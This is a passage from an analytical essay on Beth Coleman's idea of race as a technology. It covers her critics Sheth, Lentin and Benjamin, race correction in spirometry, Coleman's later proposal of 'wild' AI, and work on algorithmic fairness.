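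The disguise also stopped working. Once soldiers knew that women in Western dress might carry bombs, they searched them too, and Fanon reports that women went back to the veil and hid weapons under it. Algeria became independent in 1962, after nearly five more years of war. The film closes with the mass demonstrations of December 1960, in which crowds without disguises carried Algerian flags through the streets.

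### Snead and the cut

Obama and the women at the checkpoint both had to persuade a suspicious audience. The third example, from the literary scholar James Snead, concerns how black musicians interact with one another. In "On Repetition in Black Culture" (1981), Snead argues that every culture repeats itself but that cultures differ in whether they acknowledge it. Europeans since the Enlightenment have preferred to describe their history as progress. Black culture, he argues, repeats itself openly.

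Snead's main device is the "cut", a sudden break in a series that returns the performers to an earlier series. James Brown's band would hold a rhythm until Brown called out a phrase or the drums and horns played a short burst. On that cue the musicians moved together to a new section. A later cue cut them back to the first rhythm, which was still there for them to pick up. Snead thinks such breaks let a culture prepare for accidents, because musicians who practise interruption can absorb an unplanned one.

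Coleman can treat the cut as a tool because it has a function but no fixed identity. A shout, a drum roll or a saxophonist's name can serve as a cut, and its effect depends on the music before and after it. A newcomer to the band can also learn it, so it fits her definition of techné, a reproducible skill, better than anything in Obama's speech. The cut lets her discuss something distinctively black without saying that black people share an inner nature.

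Coleman objects that Snead leaves no room for a black subject except as the other of the white one. Snead invites this objection because his argument values black culture for being what Europe once despised and later needed. He begins with the German philosopher G. W. F. Hegel, who placed Africa outside history because he saw no development there. Snead accepts much of this description but reverses the judgement. He argues that Hegel had unknowingly described where European culture was heading, as modern writers such as James Joyce took up repetition openly.

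Coleman's criticism applies more to Snead's framing of the cut than to the cut itself. Brown's musicians listen for his cue and answer it, and we can explain how they stay together without mentioning Hegel or any white person. The criticism applies more to Coleman's other examples. Obama's ancestry worked as a lever because white voters attached a meaning to it, and the dresses in *The Battle of Algiers* worked because French soldiers attached a meaning to them.

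### Room to move

A person who uses race in this way needs other people to keep believing in it. If the soldiers had stopped judging loyalty by appearance, they would have searched everyone and caught the women. If voters had stopped caring about descent, Obama would have had no racial frame to escape, but his family history would not have qualified him to speak for the nation either. When a band changes direction on a shout, the cut does not depend on such beliefs, but it also does not change conditions outside the music, such as who owns the concert hall.

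The three examples show that people can gain some freedom to act within a system that others control, which is more than critics who see race only as a weapon would expect. They do not show anyone using race to reverse the system. Ending French rule in Algeria took an armed movement, mass demonstrations and years of pressure on the French government, and the women's disguise was one tactic among many. Obama came closest to controlling the system, since he won command of the government. But he won by persuading enough individual voters, and two years later the white Americans in Goldman's panel were, on average, as prejudiced as before he was nominated.

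## Later accounts of race as technology and their use on algorithms

In one passage, Coleman calls race an "algorithm" that people inherited from the Enlightenment and might be able to reprogram, though she wrote little about code in 2009 and none of her three examples involves a computer. An algorithm is a set of steps for turning an input into a result. The conductor on a segregated train followed one when he looked at a passenger, asked about ancestors if he was unsure, and pointed to a carriage.

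This comparison suits race better than the hammer does, but it weakens Coleman's claim that results depend on "the maker, not the tools". Polite and rude conductors alike sent black passengers to the same carriage because legislators had written that result into the rule. Passengers who wanted a different result had to get the rule changed, at a time when most black Southerners could not vote.

Coleman also warns that genomics has turned race into information. Clerks can store, copy and act on information without meeting the person it describes. Someone could mislead a soldier in Algiers by wearing a new dress, but this would not change their DNA record.

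### Sheth and Lentin on race as a means of rule

Falguni Sheth first described race as a technology in a 2004 article and developed the idea in her book *Toward a Political Philosophy of Race* (2009). The sociologist Alana Lentin summarizes the book in a blog post, *Race as a technology*. Sheth starts from the "unruly", her term for whatever the people in power see as a threat to political order. It can be a character trait, a behavior or an entire population.

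Race then has three functions. First, it is an instrument that officials use to sort the unruly into political classes. Second, it naturalizes those classes, making them look as if they rested on natural facts. Third, it hides how exposed everyone is to the violence of the law, because people see only natural differences between groups. Suppose a government that fears an attack makes men from certain countries register with the police, and defends this by describing their culture as violent. Other residents may conclude that the law threatens only that kind of person. Officials never have to mention race, which is why Sheth distrusts supposedly neutral terms such as "cultural difference". Her main example is the treatment of Muslims in the War on Terror.

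Sheth takes her argument against neutrality from the German philosopher Martin Heidegger, who thought people were most at the mercy of technology when they regarded it as "something neutral". She quotes the passage with "race" in place of "technology". The substitution alone proves little, since "money" would fit just as well. Her evidence is the history of American laws on slavery, segregation and intermarriage. Lawmakers designed the racial categories in those laws to divide people, so nobody should expect them to work equally well for another purpose.

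This is a serious objection to Coleman's account of techné, but a tool can favour one use without ruling out others. A prison wall is not neutral, for example, but prisoners still tap messages through it. Sheth's account leaves room for that sort of use but much less for Coleman's lever, because the state decides who counts as unruly and can redraw the classes when people learn to get around them.

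In *Why Race Still Matters* (2020), Lentin defines race as "a technology for the management of human difference", with the main goal of producing and maintaining white supremacy. Readers praised her for the idea, so she explained that her main reference was Chun and that she learned only in late 2021 that Sheth had used the formulation too. She also mentions Coleman, whose use of the idea she found "troubling".

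Lentin also objects that Coleman concentrates on biology, when rulers have also justified racial hierarchies by religion, culture and geography. This is a good point. People who say that Islamophobia cannot be racism because "Islam is not a race" have, in a sense, already detached race from biology, and they use this to dismiss complaints of racism. Lentin calls Coleman's treatment of Obama naive because he enforced American power abroad as president. Her broadest claim is that race has "always constrained, never freed".

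Elsewhere in the same post, Lentin concedes that people can use race in projects that resist power. She can hold both views because she separates race, as a system of rule, from the groups it creates. On this view, if members of a group unite and free themselves, their solidarity rather than race has freed them. The distinction is reasonable, but it settles part of the dispute by definition, because no example could show race freeing anyone if race is defined as a means of white supremacy. Lentin's criticism does not refute Coleman's more modest claim that people can sometimes exploit the system from inside.

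### Benjamin and the New Jim Code

In a single note, the sociologist Ruha Benjamin cites Coleman and departs from her approach. Coleman asks readers to disconnect race from biology and genetics, whereas Benjamin's *Innovating inequity* (2016) studies how scientists and engineers keep reconnecting them, often with the stated aim of helping people whom medicine has neglected.

One of her cases began in 2009, the year Coleman's essay appeared, when the UK Border Agency started a pilot project to check the stories of asylum seekers, mainly East Africans, with laboratory tests. Somalis fleeing persecution could get asylum. A caseworker who suspected that an applicant was really Kenyan could ask for saliva, nails and hair, and the results could lead to deportation. The laboratories analysed DNA and isotopes, variants of chemical elements that the body takes in from local food and water. Scientists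 were appalled. The geneticist David Balding pointed out that many national borders split ethnic groups, and the isotope specialist Janet Montgomery could not see how her methods would distinguish between people living on opposite sides of the border. The agency suspended the project after protests, but it had already used the tests on real cases.

An applicant who had read Coleman and stopped thinking of race as natural would have gained nothing, because the caseworker still had the test results. Coleman recommends a way of thinking and Benjamin describes what institutions do, so they don't strictly contradict each other. But Benjamin's case shows how little a change of attitude achieves while agencies keep buying equipment based on the idea that race is natural.

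In *The New Jim Code*, the introduction to *Race After Technology*, Benjamin (2019) extends this idea to software. She uses the term, a play on "Jim Crow" (the name for legal segregation in the American South), for new technologies that reproduce old inequalities but that people consider more objective than the systems they replaced. For example, an audit of California's gang database found that 87% of the people listed were black or Latino. Some were babies under one year old, including some recorded as self-declared gang members.

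Benjamin also challenges the idea that tools are neutral. She discusses a Microsoft advertisement for AI that happens to use Coleman's image of a hammer. In it, the rapper Common asks, "What's a hammer without a person who swings it?" Benjamin pairs the advertisement with a story from a former Apple employee who worked on speech recognition for Siri, Apple's voice assistant. His team was preparing it for Australian, Singaporean and Indian English. When he asked about African American English, his boss replied that Apple products were for the "premium market". People whose speech Siri does not recognise cannot solve that problem by using it more skilfully. Coleman asked in whose hands the hammer rests, but the designers of a product like Siri have already decided whom it should work for before anyone uses it.

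Even so, Benjamin shares more of Coleman's hope than Sheth or Lentin does. Benjamin calls race a technology built to separate and stratify people, but one that people "routinely reimagine and redeploy to their own ends". She credits both Coleman and Chun in an endnote to the passage.

Benjamin's discussion of names shows what redeploying race can involve. In a well-known American experiment, applicants with white-sounding names got 50% more callbacks from employers than equally qualified applicants with black-sounding names. Yolanda Spivey, who had been looking for work for two years, passed as white by changing the name on her résumé to Bianca White. Employers called Bianca repeatedly while the same résumé was on the same website under Spivey's real name. Benjamin asks whether this kind of passing accommodates the bias and leaves it in place. It may still be worth doing for the individual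 applicant.

### The spirometer

A spirometer measures how much air a person can blow out after a deep breath. Doctors compare the reading with the amount they expect from a healthy person of the same age, height and sex. Many devices have also applied race correction, which adjusts the expected amount for the patient's recorded race. Benjamin notes that lung specialists regard this as so normal that the machine has a button for it. In the United States, the usual correction lowered the expected amount for black patients by 10 to 15%.

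Benjamin draws on *Breathing Race into the Machine* (2014) by the historian Lundy Braun, who traces the practice back to slavery. In the 1850s Samuel Cartwright, a Southern physician, reported that black people's lungs held about a fifth less air than white people's. He used this supposed deficiency to argue that forced labour was good for black people.

To see what the button does, suppose the expected reading for a white man of a certain age and height is 4 litres, the correction is 15%, and a compensation scheme pays any worker who blows out less than 80% of the expected amount. A black worker of the same age and height blows out 2.9 litres.

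| Method | Expected reading | Scheme pays below | Result for 2.9 litres |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 4.0 litres | 3.2 litres | 73% of expected: paid |
| Race correction | 3.4 litres | 2.72 litres | 85% of expected: refused |
| One average for everyone | 3.7 litres | 2.96 litres | 78% of expected: paid |

With race correction, a black worker must lose almost half a litre more lung capacity than a white colleague before he qualifies for compensation under the scheme. In 1999 the world's largest manufacturer of insulation tried to use race correction this way to limit disability claims in a lawsuit by 15,000 asbestos workers.

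Doctors made the correction because Black patients have lower readings on average in large surveys, so a doctor who ignores this may diagnose lung disease in healthy people. The argument depends on why the readings are lower. Body proportions may explain part of the gap, but bad air, dangerous work and poor nutrition in childhood also reduce lung capacity. To the extent that these cause the gap, the correction treats damage as normal.

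In 2023 the American Thoracic Society, the professional body for lung specialists, recommended replacing separate racial equations with a single average one, as in the last row of the table. The following year, James Diao and colleagues estimated in the New England Journal of Medicine that the change could raise yearly disability payments to black veterans by more than a billion dollars and reduce payments to white veterans by about half a billion. White claimants lose because the new limit is lower for them. In the table, a white worker with a reading of 3.1 litres falls below the old limit of 3.2 but not below the new one of 2.96. The researchers also found that the old and new equations predicted symptoms and deaths about equally well, which weakens the medical case for the correction but doesn't show that the average equation is more accurate.

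A black patient can benefit from the correction. Suppose the man in the table applies to become a firefighter, and the fire service requires at least 80% of the expected reading. He passes only with the correction, though the same correction would count against him in a compensation claim. The effect of the tool therefore depends on its use, as Coleman held.

But the claimant cannot press the button himself. A manufacturer chose the size of the correction, an employer or insurer set the limit, and a technician recorded his race, perhaps after only a glance. He could tell the technician before the compensation test that he is white, which would raise his expected reading without changing his breath. This would be another case of passing, and it would work only if the technician believed him. Specialists made the change that helps claimants in general by rewriting the equation. That change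 fits Coleman's remark about reprogramming an algorithm much better than her image of a person navigating with a cane.

### Coleman on wild AI

Coleman now works on AI herself. According to the University of Toronto Mississauga profile *Beth Coleman*, she has been a senior visiting researcher at Google and is writing a book about AI as a general-purpose technology.

In *Technology of the Surround* (2021), her main statement on the subject, Coleman argues that people should make AI "more wild, not less". She is criticizing supervised learning, in which engineers adjust a system until its answers match the labels people have already given to a set of examples. Her example is a program that learns from labelled pictures to tell Samoyeds, which are fluffy white dogs, from white wolves. The method works well for dogs, but if a bank trains a system on past loan decisions, and its staff used to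 turn down black applicants, the system will learn to turn them down too. Coleman doubts that more varied examples or greater transparency will fix this, because engineers build such systems to repeat a pattern they have already chosen.

She puts more hope in unsupervised learning, in which a system finds its own groupings in unlabelled data. Her main example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go. It began with random moves, played against itself for three days and developed strategies outside traditional human play.

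AlphaGo Zero is a weaker example than it looks, because most researchers class it as reinforcement learning, a separate method in which a program learns from rewards. Coleman acknowledges that designers supplied the rules and the goal. Go players agree on what counts as winning, but people disagree about what a fair loan or a fair sentence would be, so somebody has to decide before a program can practise. She also admits that language systems trained on unlabelled internet text picked up racism and sexism very quickly. She replies that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, might have produced different text if it had been trained on Frantz Fanon and other anticolonial writers. That may well be true, but someone would have had to choose those writers, which brings back the question of who controls the tool. Coleman accepts that engineers still need to document and audit their data.

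Coleman returns to race as technology in this article, treating it as one form of what she calls "black techné". Her model is the maroon, a person who escaped from slavery into the swamps and forests of the Americas. She compares race as technology to a trapdoor or an escape hatch, which is a smaller claim than her 2009 comparison to a lever. The examples in her 2009 essay support the smaller claim better, since the women in *The Battle of Algiers* got through a checkpoint but did not take control of the army.

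Coleman has also turned against the image of the prosthesis, which her critics attacked. She wants AI as "a partner as opposed to a prosthetic", and argues that Western philosophers who treated technology as an extension of man helped sort people into those who counted as subjects and those who served as equipment. Armond Towns had made a similar point about Black bodies the year before. Coleman doesn't explain how this change affects her earlier example of the blind man's cane.

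Coleman tried out the idea of wild AI in an art project based on Octavia Butler's *Xenogenesis* novels, in which Lilith Iyapo, a black woman, has to form bonds with aliens for humanity to survive. University of Toronto Mississauga's article on the exhibition, *Octavia Butler, aliens and more*, describes how she collected Afrofuturist pictures from the internet and used unsupervised learning to generate new ones. One series merges a black female figure with non-human forms, and another, inspired by the Black Panther Party, places historical figures in landscapes. The publisher of the accompanying book, Coleman's *Reality Was Whatever Happened*, presents the project as a prompt to reconsider race and computing. Coleman chose the source pictures and curated the results, so the project shows an artist's skill with a tool at least as much as it shows wild AI. The pictures also carry little risk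 for anyone, unlike a system that invents its own categories for borrowers.

### Who took the idea from whom

The clearest link between Coleman's essay and research on algorithms is an endnote in Benjamin's *Race After Technology*, because the book became a standard reference in the field. Many later writers cite Benjamin or Chun for the idea of race as technology without mentioning Coleman.

*Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* (Hanna, Denton and colleagues, 2020) belongs to this second group. They credit Chun and Benjamin with the observation that race operates both with and as technology, and do not cite Coleman. In 2021, Coleman thanked Emily Denton for comments on *Technology of the Surround*.

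Hanna and colleagues examine research that tests whether software treats groups equally, which usually treats a person's race as a fixed fact. They discuss the field's best-known dispute, over COMPAS, a program that estimates whether defendants will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found in 2016 that black and white defendants received high risk scores at different rates, and researchers have argued over the figures ever since. The figures depend on racial labels from the sheriff's office in Broward County, Florida, and one of the journalists told Hanna and colleagues that he did not know how the county had assigned the labels. The sociologist Pamela Oliver told them that the race recorded for one person can differ between records, even within a single jurisdiction. Anyone who measures bias with such labels therefore relies on decisions by police or clerks about who was black.

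The paper also bears on Coleman's hopes for unsupervised learning. Sebastian Benthall and Bruce Haynes had suggested letting an unsupervised system find "race-like" groups in data on segregation, so that engineers could correct for inequality without using official racial categories. Hanna and colleagues expect people to interpret these groups as races even if the system finds them without human labels, as customers of DNA-testing companies do with their ancestry results.

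The term "black techné" is still in use. In September 2025, Maurice Jones, a doctoral student at Concordia University, gave a talk in Toronto about feral.ai, a project that rethinks AI through marronage, the practice of escaping slavery and living beyond its reach. He presented marronage and black techné as traditions for imagining a different kind of AI, according to the Knowledge Media Design Institute's *Recap // A Maroon's Technical Practice with Maurice Jones* (2025).
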